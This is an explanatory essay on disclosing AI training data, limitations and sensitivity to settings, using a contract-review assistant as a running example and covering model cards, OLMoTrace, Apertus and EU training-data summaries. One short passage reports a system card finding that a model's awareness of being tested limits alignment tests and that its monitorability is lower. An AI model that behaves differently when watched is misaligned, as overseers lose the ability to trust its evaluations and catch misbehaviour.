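# Responsible AI by design: disclosing training data, limitations and sensitivity to settings

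## What responsible by design means for an AI that works with people

Responsible AI by design means that developers address safety, fairness and openness from the design phase on. For a system that works with people, a large part of this is disclosure, the information developers give about the system to people outside their team. Three disclosures are most useful to someone deciding whether to follow the system's advice: what data the developers trained it on, where it performs poorly, and how much its results change with its settings. Researchers began to propose standard documents for this information in 2018. Large developers now publish some of it with their major models, and in 2025 and 2026 the European Union and California made training data summaries a legal requirement.

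### A contract assistant and its parts

Suppose a manufacturer has a team of six, two of them lawyers, who review supplier contracts. The manufacturer buys an AI assistant from a legal-software firm. When a reviewer uploads a contract, the assistant marks the clauses that depart from the manufacturer's standard terms, explains why it marked each one, and suggests new wording, which the reviewer accepts or rejects.

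The software firm pays an AI company for access to the general-purpose language model inside this product, rather than training its own. A language model is a trained network whose learned numbers (the weights) turn an input text into an output text. The reviewers use a system made up of the model, the firm's instructions to it, the file of standard terms, a tool that searches old contracts, some filters and a screen. One model can be part of many systems. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a handbook for managers from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of Claude.ai and Claude Code, two products that use the same model.

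A developer trains a model or builds a system, and a deployer puts it to use in a product or a workplace. The software firm is both, because it deploys the model and develops the assistant, which the manufacturer then deploys. If the assistant overlooks a ruinous clause, the software firm cannot simply blame the AI company. According to *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, a producer who integrates other people's components is usually responsible for the whole product, as a car maker is for a car with defective tires. But the firm can tell its customers only what the AI company has disclosed about the model and what its own tests have found.

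Training data means all the material used to fit the model, including the huge text collections of the first stage and the chosen examples and human feedback of later tuning. If the software firm tunes the model further on its own contracts, those count too. Settings are everything that someone can change without retraining, such as the wording of the instructions, the temperature (how much chance affects the choice of each word), how much the model reasons before it answers, the numerical precision of the calculation, and the tools. A configuration is one model with one complete choice of settings.

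A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For the assistant, it might be 500 contracts in which lawyers have marked every limit on liability, and the score would be the share of those limits that the assistant finds. The score applies only to the configuration tested, since the same model may score differently with less reasoning effort or without the search tool.

### Decisions, principles and blame

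Writers use "by design" in slightly different senses. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) uses it to mean building AI systems responsibly from the very beginning to prevent trouble later. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) distinguishes ethics by design, which concerns how a system behaves once people use it, from ethics for designers, which concerns the codes and rules that govern the people who develop it. The two senses of "by design" are compatible. Responsibility by design consists of the decisions people make while building a system, before anyone relies on it, that determine how it will behave toward its users and what they will be able to know about it.

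For the contract assistant, most of these decisions look minor, such as whether the software firm logs the source of each contract in the tuning set, or whether it tests on scanned pages as well as clean files. But if the firm keeps no log, it cannot describe its data accurately two years later, even if it wants to. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, by Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, argues for writing documentation during development because teams commonly write it afterwards, when relevant information may already be lost.

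Declaring principles is different from designing a system responsibly, and much more common. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 public-private initiatives that had issued statements of principle. Those principles resemble the ones in medical ethics, but Mittelstadt doubted that they would work as well in AI, because AI development lacks medicine's common aims and duties to the patient, its professional norms, its proven methods for translating principles into practice, and its legal and professional accountability. A company can sincerely endorse transparency and still sell a contract assistant without giving buyers any way to find out whether its training data included contracts in German.

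Blame is assigned after the ruinous clause has cost somebody money. The chapter *Transparency and Accountability* treats accountability and culpability as essentially matters of blame, such as who must fix the problem and who pays. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reproduces different definitions from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. She defines accountability as the need to explain and justify one's decisions to the people one deals with. Her definition of responsibility is the one that matters for design, because she describes it as something that developers and organisations take on themselves "at all stages of development".

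People can, however, make a decision early without noticing that it has an ethical side. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, a field where almost everyone has a strong ethical purpose. The interviewees' professions and institutions shaped which issues they recognised as ethical problems. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore reject the usual account, in which good principles fail to reach practice. People often treat the choice of data, and of proxies for what they want to detect, as technical and leave ethics to a separate or later assessment. For instance, features of escort advertisements that serve as signs of trafficking also occur in consensual sex work. Similarly, an engineer who tunes the contract assistant on American company filings because they are free is partly deciding whose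 contracts it will misread.

Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot show how common this is. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies and located responsible AI in everyday decisions, trade-offs and workflows. It found that companies increasingly adopt documentation and similar tools, but practitioners still lack training, organisational support and tools that fit their particular product. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia, so the findings mainly describe Western industry.

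### What a collaborator needs to know

The best-known statement of what an AI system should tell its users at the start is *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), by Amershi, Weld and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft. The paper reduces 168 candidate recommendations to 18 guidelines. The first is "Make clear what the system can do." The second is to make clear how well the system can do it, by helping the user understand how often it may make mistakes.

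They then asked 49 design practitioners to look for applications and violations of each guideline in 20 popular products, including music recommenders, step counters and voice assistants. The practitioners found the first guideline widely applied, but the second was among those with many more violations than applications. Even a clear application of the second could be as slight as a music service's phrase "we think you'll like". Most participants worked at a single large software company, and the products are from 2019, so the exact counts matter little now. The general pattern is still relevant, though, because products tend to advertise their functions without disclosing their error rates.

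Stating a limitation follows the second guideline. If reviewers are told that the assistant misses one liability cap in ten on scanned contracts, they know to read the scans themselves. Disclosing training data helps where nobody has run a test. A lawyer who learns that nearly all the contracts in the tuning set fall under New York law has reason to be careful with a German one, even if no published score mentions Germany. Settings matter because an error rate applies to a particular configuration, and the software firm may have chosen a cheaper one than the AI company tested. Amershi and colleagues had already noted that AI components behave inconsistently because of "nuances of tasks and settings", and that the same input may get a different response after an update.

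Professionals seem to want much of this information. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* describes a study of what radiologists wanted to know before they would trust an automated cancer-prognosis system. They asked how it compared with human experts, what it had difficulty with, and what volume, types and diversity of data the developer had used to train it. The evidence on ordinary users is less favourable. Smith and Luka report a 2026 survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers in which end users put citations, privacy information and confidence indicators first, while developers and policymakers gave more weight to training data.

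On the contract team, then, the data disclosure is probably most useful to whoever chooses and sets up the assistant. The other five may never read it. None of the radiologists' questions listed in the chapter is about settings, so the case for disclosing sensitivity to settings rests more on how the technology works than on user demand.

### Disclosure and its neighbours

Several other practices are also called transparency. *Transparency Regulation Toolkit for Responsible AI* (Krook, Winter and colleagues, 2024), written for small and medium-sized firms, lists labels, watermarks, disclaimers, data transparency, model cards and explainable AI as separate techniques. A supplier who sees a label on the marked-up draft learns that an AI worked on it, but not whether the AI is good at contracts.

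Explaining a single output is closer to disclosure and easier to confuse with it. Amershi and colleagues have a separate guideline on explaining why the system did what it did, and their participants confused it with the guideline on capabilities eight times. Suppose the assistant explains that it marked clause 14 because the clause caps the supplier's liability at a lower sum than the standard terms allow. That explanation may be good even if the assistant missed four other clauses in the contract. Disclosure has to cover those misses, which explanations of outputs leave out because a missed clause produces no output.

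Unlike disclosure, auditing requires someone other than the developer to examine the system or the developer's assertions about it. Chmielinski and colleagues value documentation partly because it makes auditing easier, and they call documentation necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

Releasing a model's weights is a form of openness that lets anyone download and run the model. But a developer can release them without writing a model card, which describes the model, or a data card, which describes a dataset. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists both cards as components separate from the weights.

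Two cases show how much openness differs from disclosure. In the first, the AI company posts its model's weights but keeps the training data secret. The software firm can now run its 500 contracts through the model at any setting, find the weak spots and keep a copy that won't change. With enough money and skill, it can work out two of the three disclosures for itself, the model's limitations and its sensitivity to settings. But it can't recover a list of training sources from the weights, so it can't be sure that its test contracts were absent from the training data. If they were present, the test score would overstate how well the model handles new contracts.

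Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are real examples of the opposite case, a closed model with thorough documentation. Anthropic published a long report on tests and safeguards with the models in June 2026, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. A software firm that builds on such a model gets many test results without running the tests itself, but it has no copy of the model to examine. It also learns hardly more about the training data than it would with the open weights.

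### From datasheets to system cards

The documents in use today grew out of a few proposals made within about four years. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, wanted every language dataset to come with a statement explaining why its makers chose these texts, which language and variety the texts contain, who the speakers and annotators were, and in what situation people produced the words. They cite surveys of papers at two conferences, which found that between 33% and 81% did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English. They drew on value sensitive design, an approach that brings human values into technical work, and thought that a data statement should ideally be written when the dataset is created.

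*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. Its questions cover seven areas: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Dataset creators should read all the questions before collecting any data, when a question without a good answer can still lead them to change the dataset's design. For the same reason, Gebru and colleagues did not want anyone to automate the writing of datasheets. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

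Model cards moved the attention from the data to the trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections:

- model details
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors, such as demographic groups, instruments and environments across which performance may vary
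- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly asks developers to break results down by group and by combinations of groups, since an average can hide a face detector's failures on darker-skinned women. Its two worked examples are a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. It expects less disclosure about training data. The template says this section "may not be possible to provide in practice" and asks in that case for a minimum, such as how the data divide over various factors. The template has no section for settings, only a prompt under metrics for decision thresholds, the score above which the model's answer counts as a yes. That was perhaps enough for a smile detector.

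*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still uses section names from the 2019 template and has a language model fill in the sections. Automation may well leave fewer blanks, but it loses the reflection that Gebru and colleagues hoped answering the questions would prompt in people.

In February 2022 Meta published a prototype system card for the part of Instagram that ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) points out that models interact differently in different systems, so a card for each model does not describe the whole system. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) describes a system card as an overview of the system's components, how they interact and how the system uses different pieces of data. Meta hoped that nonexperts would understand the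 card, but foresaw that it would go out of date as the system changed and that too much detail could help attackers. OpenAI adopted the name for documents about its image generators, and a footnote in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration.

Leading developers now publish much longer documents under that name than Mitchell's group or Meta had in mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers one model in two configurations. Fable, the configuration for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said the document runs to more than 200 pages, and called it a model card in one paragraph and a system card in the next, which suggests how loosely people use the terms.

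These documents do contain unflattering admissions. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, also from September, OpenAI discusses how the model's awareness of being tested limits what can be concluded from the alignment tests. It also reports that the model's monitorability, roughly how well overseers can detect misbehaviour, is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Information about settings also appears, though in scattered places. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. One changed the result for Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Fable 5 had done best at "high effort", not "max effort" as the card first stated. Anyone who relied on the original text to configure a product would have picked the wrong setting for that task.

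The software firm still has to make its own disclosure, because only it knows the assistant's instructions, search tool and results on contracts. Smith and Luka argue that deployers keep real responsibility for the system even when they have little control over the model. The firm also cannot count on its customers to read what the AI company publishes. In the Berkeley survey, only 32% of end users reported ever having opened a model card.

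### Three tests for a disclosure

A disclosure should be complete and clear. The contract team can't act on a statement like "We trained the model on a diverse mix of text," and reviewers may not find the answer they need in a 200-page document even if it is there. Chmielinski and colleagues ask that documentation be comparable, legible and up to date. Researchers have also built scores that count how many items a developer discloses.

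The disclosure should also be true, and detail doesn't guarantee that. The software firm could fill in every section of a model card and still report an error rate from only its twenty easiest contracts. To find that out, someone needs independent evidence, such as test results on contracts the firm has never seen.

A disclosure should also be useful. Smith and Luka define transparency by usefulness, not by disclosure alone. For people who work with an AI system, usefulness means appropriate reliance, where they follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The six reviewers might read an accurate, well-written warning about scanned contracts and go on accepting the assistant's proposals as before. They might also become so wary that they reject good proposals on clean files. Experiments on reliance can distinguish these outcomes by comparing people's decisions with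 and without the disclosure.

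## Levels of training-data disclosure

Developers can disclose as little about their training data as one sentence mentioning public web pages, or as much as a downloadable copy of every page. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels of disclosure in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. At the first two, a developer only describes the dataset and how it obtained the material. The other three let outsiders check whether the data includes a given item, access part of the data, or access all of it.

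### Describing the data

Facts about the dataset include its size, the kinds of source (web pages, books, video), what the developer used each kind for, how it cleaned and filtered the data, and whether the data contain personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic (model-generated) text. Disclosing these facts takes little work if the team kept records. The software firm might state that its tuning set holds 12,000 contracts, that four in five come from American company filings, and that it removed scanned copies. A buyer can conclude that the assistant was tuned on few foreign contracts and no scans, but can't tell whether the set includes a particular contract.

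Facts about how the developer obtained the data cover when and how it was collected, licences, consent, vendors and their contracts, and who labelled the data and for what pay. These facts take more work to assemble because vendors hold some of them. A publisher can use them to see whether the developer bought a licence, and a customer who objects to underpaid labelling can go elsewhere. Both have to trust the developer, however, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or what the labellers earned. Any challenge may have to come from workers, vendors or consumers who know the published facts are wrong.

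### Giving access to the data

Membership access lets someone check whether the training data include a particular web page, book or piece of code. The developer needs a searchable index for this, and building one is a large undertaking. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a full-text index for the training data of Apertus, an open Swiss model. The team built it on a supercomputer and covered 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the data. More than two fifths of the data are not indexed, so a text that a search fails to find may still be in the training data.

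Even with a complete index, "included" needs a definition. A novel might be present only as three paragraphs in a review. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) counts a text as a member if any run of *n* tokens from it occurs in the training data. If *n* is the length of the whole text, only a complete copy counts, and if *n* is small, a shared phrase is enough. According to Shen and colleagues, the paper's main finding is that a model can reproduce a text word for word even when the training data contain none of its runs of *n* tokens, because the model assembles the text from fragments. A developer could therefore train on slightly altered copies of a book and truthfully say that, under the agreed definition, the book was not included.

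Partial access means that the developer releases some of its datasets, a sample, or the prompts it used to generate synthetic text. A sample is easy to publish, but its value depends on who picks it. If 1% of the software firm's tuning contracts were German, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This calculation would not apply if the firm hand-picked the 300 contracts. Even a random sample is nearly useless for checking whether the training data include a particular book among millions.

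Outsiders who have the whole dataset can count, search and filter it themselves, and with enough computing power they can retrain the model on altered data. Full access also creates the most legal risk for the developer and gives competitors the most help. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* calls even fully open training data "all but inscrutable" to most scientists because there is so much of it.

### Four questions and the specification gap

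Suppose a novelist wants to know whether an AI company trained on her book. A law may require the company to state whether its data contain copyrighted works. Copyright begins when somebody writes a work, so any large collection of books or web pages will usually contain some, and she cannot learn from a "yes" whether her novel is among them. She needs membership access, which would let her check for that specific book. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for this mismatch between a law's aim, such as protecting authors, and a required disclosure that cannot achieve it. When they wrote, in January 2026, they found no policy that required membership access.

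If a company says only that its training data include personal information, a man who once described his illness on a web forum could use that statement to look for a product trained without such information, but he couldn't tell whether the company used his post. Asking the model about himself won't settle the question either, since a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it. Researchers can use statistical tests to infer from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, but these tests give much weaker evidence than searching the data.

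A researcher who scores models on a benchmark wants to know whether the test questions leaked into the training data. A description of the data helps somewhat, because the developer can explain how it searched for and removed test questions. To check that explanation, the researcher needs a membership answer for every question. The software firm's benchmark would require 500 queries, and a search for exact wording would still miss translated or paraphrased contracts.

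The contract team asks whether the training data cover German law. A description of the data is more useful for this question than for the other three, provided it is specific enough, such as a count of legal documents by country rather than just "publicly available online content". If the team also wants to know how well the data represent German commercial practice, somebody has to examine a large random sample or the whole dataset.

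An index would allow a more precise check. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes how to test whether a model's pretraining data (the huge text collection used in the first stage of training) contain the answer to a question. The method treats each question as unanswerable until it finds a relevant document. It first searches for documents that share key terms with the question and its known answer, and a language model checks whether any of them contains the needed information. If none does, the method searches again by similarity of meaning. The software firm could run a hundred questions about German liability law through this search and count how many have answers in the data.

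Training-data coverage is only indirect evidence of a model's competence. Shen and colleagues note that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, since developers can give some examples extra weight during training. If the team can get both, a test on German contracts is more useful than a list of training sources.

### Enforcement and impact

Shen and colleagues describe two further gaps, which would remain even if a law asked for exactly the right information. One is the enforcement gap, the difference between what a law requires and what anyone makes sure happens. They draw a comparison with American nutrition labels, which many advocates of AI transparency use as a model. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that labels on 48% of products misstated vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling,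 and between 1998 and 2008 obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

A training-data disclosure is harder to check than the vitamin content on a cereal label, because a laboratory can test the cereal, but an inspector with access only to the model can't recover the dataset. California's disclosure law doesn't name an agency to enforce it. Developers also have a reason to stay vague, since an honest disclosure can supply evidence for a copyright or privacy suit that costs far more than the penalty for saying too little.

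The impact gap is the gap between publishing information and changing what people do. One cause is that readers can't absorb the information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) surveyed end users, builders and policymakers. In all three groups, training data information was among the features whose perceived availability fell furthest short of their perceived importance. But 112 respondents could not say whether such information was available. Shen and colleagues prefer disclosures written for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn them into advice. For the contract team's product, the software firm could read the AI company's data summary and tell the reviewers in one sentence to be careful with German clauses.

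Another cause is a lack of alternatives. If every capable model learned from copyrighted books, a customer who objects has no other capable model to choose. Apertus is one attempt to provide an alternative. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit the model's competitiveness. Developers can also comply with disclosure rules without changing their practices. After American rules made sesame a labelled allergen, more foods listed it, since a company runs little risk by reporting too much. An AI developer can likewise declare that all its datasets "may include" copyrighted or personal material.

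### Fully open models

A few developers publish everything. The best-known models released this way are probably the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In Ai2's post *Olmo 3*, which announced a new generation in November 2025, a model counts as fully open if its training data, code and weights are all public. The technical report, also called *Olmo 3* (2025), uses the term "model flow" for a model's complete history, including every training stage, dataset and intermediate version. Someone with the model flow can compare the model before and after it was trained on a certain dataset, which isn't possible with only the final weights.

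Most people can't repeat the training of a large model, however much its developer publishes. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, addresses this with five much smaller models and 1,707 intermediate versions. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, so a university group could alter the data and train it again. However, these are research models, and the smallest is unsuitable for practical work such as reviewing contracts.

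ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre develop Apertus, which they designed to be open and to comply with data law. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. The report lists each source dataset, the training stage at which it was introduced and its number of tokens. An appendix covers Swiss data that the team did not use in pretraining. The team also published code that recreates the training data, so readers don't have to rely on the description alone.

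The Apertus team applied website owners' opt-outs retroactively to its training data. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Most developers who respect these files apply them only at the time of the crawl, so an objection made in 2024 does not remove a page copied in 2018. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ranked websites by how much text they contributed, took the top million English and the top million non-English ones, and fetched their robots.txt files as of January 2025. If a file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the site's pages from all the data for 2013 to 2024. This filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

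However, they treated a missing file as permission, and only a website's owner can opt out, so the novelist cannot exclude a copy of the book that somebody posts on another site. On 24 July, CSCS (2026) announced the second version of the model, which accepts images and sound as well as text. Its model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, promises to respect opt-outs only "where possible".

### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

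Ai2 also built a tool that searches the training data for the words a user has just read. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works on a model with 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. It processes each answer in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word, and the tool drops any stretch that lies inside a longer match.
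2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each one, which gives long stretches of rare words the lowest scores, and keeps the lowest-scoring ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten training documents that contain each stretch. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and also passages from the same document.
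5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the user's question and the answer, giving rare words more weight, and uses colour to show which are most relevant.

The first step would be very slow if the tool searched trillions of tokens for every possible stretch of an answer, since an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the test, contains about 105,000 of them. Liu and colleagues avoid this by sorting every position in the training data in advance, in dictionary order of the text that follows it. For each token of the answer, the tool finds where the text starting at that token would fall in this order. The longest match must begin at one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup per token is enough. Each lookup takes about 40 steps, because every step halves the remaining list. On a server with 40 terabytes of disk space, finding and fetching the matches took 4.46 seconds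 on average.

In one OLMoTrace example, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace highlights the words and shows web pages that contain them, often with a URL so the user can judge the source. In another example, the model solves a competition problem and writes a line of arithmetic ending in 210, which also occurs word for word in the data used for later tuning. The match doesn't show whether the model copied the line, because a model that had learned to calculate would have written the same one.

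For this reason, a match doesn't prove that a document caused the output. If the contract assistant wrote that the laws of New York govern an agreement, the tool might find the same words in thousands of contracts and show ten of them. Removing any one of the ten from the training data probably wouldn't change the answer. The document that most influenced an answer may also express the idea in different words, and then the tool won't show it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or even as evidence for it. When they had another language model rate the top five documents for each answer, only 55% were rated relevant.

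A failure to find a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, so the tool did well on pieces of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on pieces longer than 15. Changing the party names, dates and sums in a contract would probably cause the same problem.

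To get closer to causes, researchers have to estimate what would happen if the data were different, or change the data and observe the result. According to Liu and colleagues, influence functions, which estimate the effect of a single training example, need too much computation for trillions of tokens. The smaller datasets used in later tuning are easier to work with. In September 2026 Ai2 reported that the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in Ai2's open tuning data and then tested targeted fixes. A month earlier, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* had described work that traced a model's social reasoning to kinds of text and found that dialogue-rich writing about people had an outsized influence. Both projects needed access to the data itself, not just a list of sources.

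### Objections to fuller access

The privacy objection is the hardest to answer. Web data contain people's names, addresses and misfortunes, and a search tool makes them easier to find, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge about their own. Most of this material was already public, but a searchable index can expose a forum post that nobody has read for ten years. The developer can remove some of it first. Hernández-Cano and colleagues replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. Their method relies on the fixed formats of these details, so it doesn't remove information such as someone's account of an illness.

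Deletion is also difficult after release, since nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Swiss AI handles deletion requests by updating its filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and it urges users to replace their old copies. Telling people whether a given text is in the training data exposes much less than publishing the data in full, but someone who guessed a sentence from a private letter could still use the answer to confirm the guess.

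Copyright exposure is a weaker reason for secrecy. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) acknowledges that disclosure may open companies to liability while the law is unsettled, and suggests mandatory disclosure as a remedy. For a novelist, that exposure is the purpose of disclosure, because she can't enforce her copyright without knowing that someone has infringed it. Apertus shows that a developer can reduce the risk by choosing its data more carefully, though this leaves it with less data and perhaps data of lower quality.

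Companies also object that disclosure helps their rivals, an argument xAI has made in court against the Californian law. The argument has some merit. Before choosing their data mixture, Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained small models on several candidates and found that one educational dataset gave the largest gain, a result any competitor can now use for free. Shen and colleagues reply that openness about data could let new companies enter the market, but that would benefit the public rather than the firm that paid for the experiments. The objection is stronger against publishing the whole recipe than against providing a list of sources or a membership service, although Shen and colleagues concede that even membership access may reveal something about how a company trains its models.

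One compromise is to give only vetted people access to training data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms, and a US court allowed rights holders to inspect training data in a lawsuit against OpenAI. A similar scheme could cover training data more generally. A researcher could sign a confidentiality agreement, run searches on the developer's computers and publish only the totals. This would address much of the privacy objection and most of the commercial one. It would suit the benchmark researcher well, but the novelist would need someone else to run her query. An inspector who searched only for exact wording would also miss paraphrases and translations.

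A combination may serve these four readers best. The developer would publish a detailed list of sources for the contract team, answer membership queries from the other three, and give vetted inspectors full access to check that the answers were honest. The developer wouldn't have to publish the data, but somebody would have to pay for the index and choose the inspectors. Shen and colleagues caution against rules that overburden small companies without changing what large ones do.

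### When the source is a model or a user

All five levels assume that a text has a source somebody can name, such as a website or a publisher. Synthetic text complicates this because its immediate source is a model with its own training data. Apertus, for example, was trained on a synthetic set of instructions and tasks in its last stage of pretraining, and its developers used a Qwen model to rate samples of computer code for quality. Ai2 classes Qwen 2.5 as open-weights, not fully open, so tracing the influences on Apertus eventually leads to data that only Qwen's developer can see.

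The novelist's case also becomes harder. If a model trained on her book wrote summaries of it, and another developer trained a model on those summaries, a search for her sentences would find nothing, even though the second model had been trained on her plot. A developer would have to disclose which model generated the text, and with what prompts, to reveal this chain, and it may prefer not to. OpenAI's terms of use, for instance, forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models, so naming the model could mean admitting a breach of contract.

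A developer can rarely name the people who wrote its user data or publish what they wrote. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Apertus researchers will receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton. Stating that the data include feedback from consenting Lumo users would be accurate, but it would not show what those users had pasted into their conversations. The same problem would arise if the software firm tuned its assistant on the wording that the six reviewers accept and reject. The firm would list the source as "customer feedback", but much of the text would belong to the manufacturer's suppliers, who had not agreed to its use.

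## Training-data laws and the summaries developers publish

The European Union and California both require developers to publish a description of their training data. Neither requires them to let anyone search the data, so both laws fall within the two lowest levels of disclosure. The EU gives developers a form to fill in, and California gives them a list of topics to cover. OpenAI has published a document under each law, so readers can compare what it discloses under each.

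### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This duty also applies to open-source models, although the Act exempts them from some others. The Act's preamble says the summary should be "generally comprehensive" and need not be "technically detailed". The European Commission had to turn these phrases into questions for developers to answer. Its AI Office held a consultation in 2024, received more than 430 responses, and published the resulting *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* in July 2025.

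The Commission intended the summaries for several kinds of reader. Copyright holders and people whose personal data ended up in a model need information to enforce their rights. Companies that build on a model, like the software firm behind the contract assistant, can judge how diverse the data are and correct for gaps. Researchers can study a model's limits, and customers can find out whether a developer trained on their data or on another model's output.

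The template has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, describes the languages in the data, and gives the date of the newest material. It also ticks one of three size bands for each of text, images, audio and video. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

The second part covers the sources, under six headings. The Commission asks for more detail about sources that are already public and less where it sees trade secrets at stake:

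- For public datasets, the developer names and links to every "large" one, meaning one that exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type (text, for example) used in training. It describes the others in general terms.
- For data licensed from rights holders, it answers yes or no and ticks the types of content. It names other private datasets only if their use is publicly known or it wants to make it so.
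- For web pages that it crawled itself or had someone crawl, it names the crawlers, describes how they behave, gives the dates and the kinds of site, and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
- For user data, it describes the products that the data came from.
- For synthetic data, it names the models that generated the data, if they are on the market.
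- Under "other sources" it describes the rest, such as books it scanned or examples that hired people wrote.

In the third part, on data processing, developers explain how they respected copyright owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content. EU copyright law lets developers copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has opted out.

The summary must cover every stage of training, but developers don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources or list individual works. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers answer rights holders who ask whether they scraped a domain the summary doesn't list. That would be a limited form of membership access, covering websites but not individual texts. A developer that trains the model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

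The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to recover. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duty by requesting corrections and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether a particular work was in the training data.

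### OpenAI's answers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market. OpenAI ticks the top size band for all four types of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Because the top band has no upper limit, Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would be in the same text band as a model trained on ten times as much. Readers therefore learn very little from this field about how much data a large developer used.

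OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a nonprofit collects and anyone can download. It doesn't link to the archive or explain which parts it used, though the Commission asks for both. It also ticks images, audio and video as types of public data but names no dataset for any of them. If no public image dataset exceeds 3% of the total, the threshold under the 3% rule, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3% each would add up to only 99%. The same goes for audio and for video. OpenAI may well have used that many, or the field may be incomplete, and a reader can't tell which.

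The template's question about commercial licences has two options, yes and no. OpenAI added a third, "Other", and ticked it, explaining that it enters "broad partnerships" which may include access to archives and other non-public content. But it also ticked all four types of content in the follow-up question, which is only for developers who answered yes. OpenAI confirmed that it obtained other private datasets from third parties but did not name them, which the template allows.

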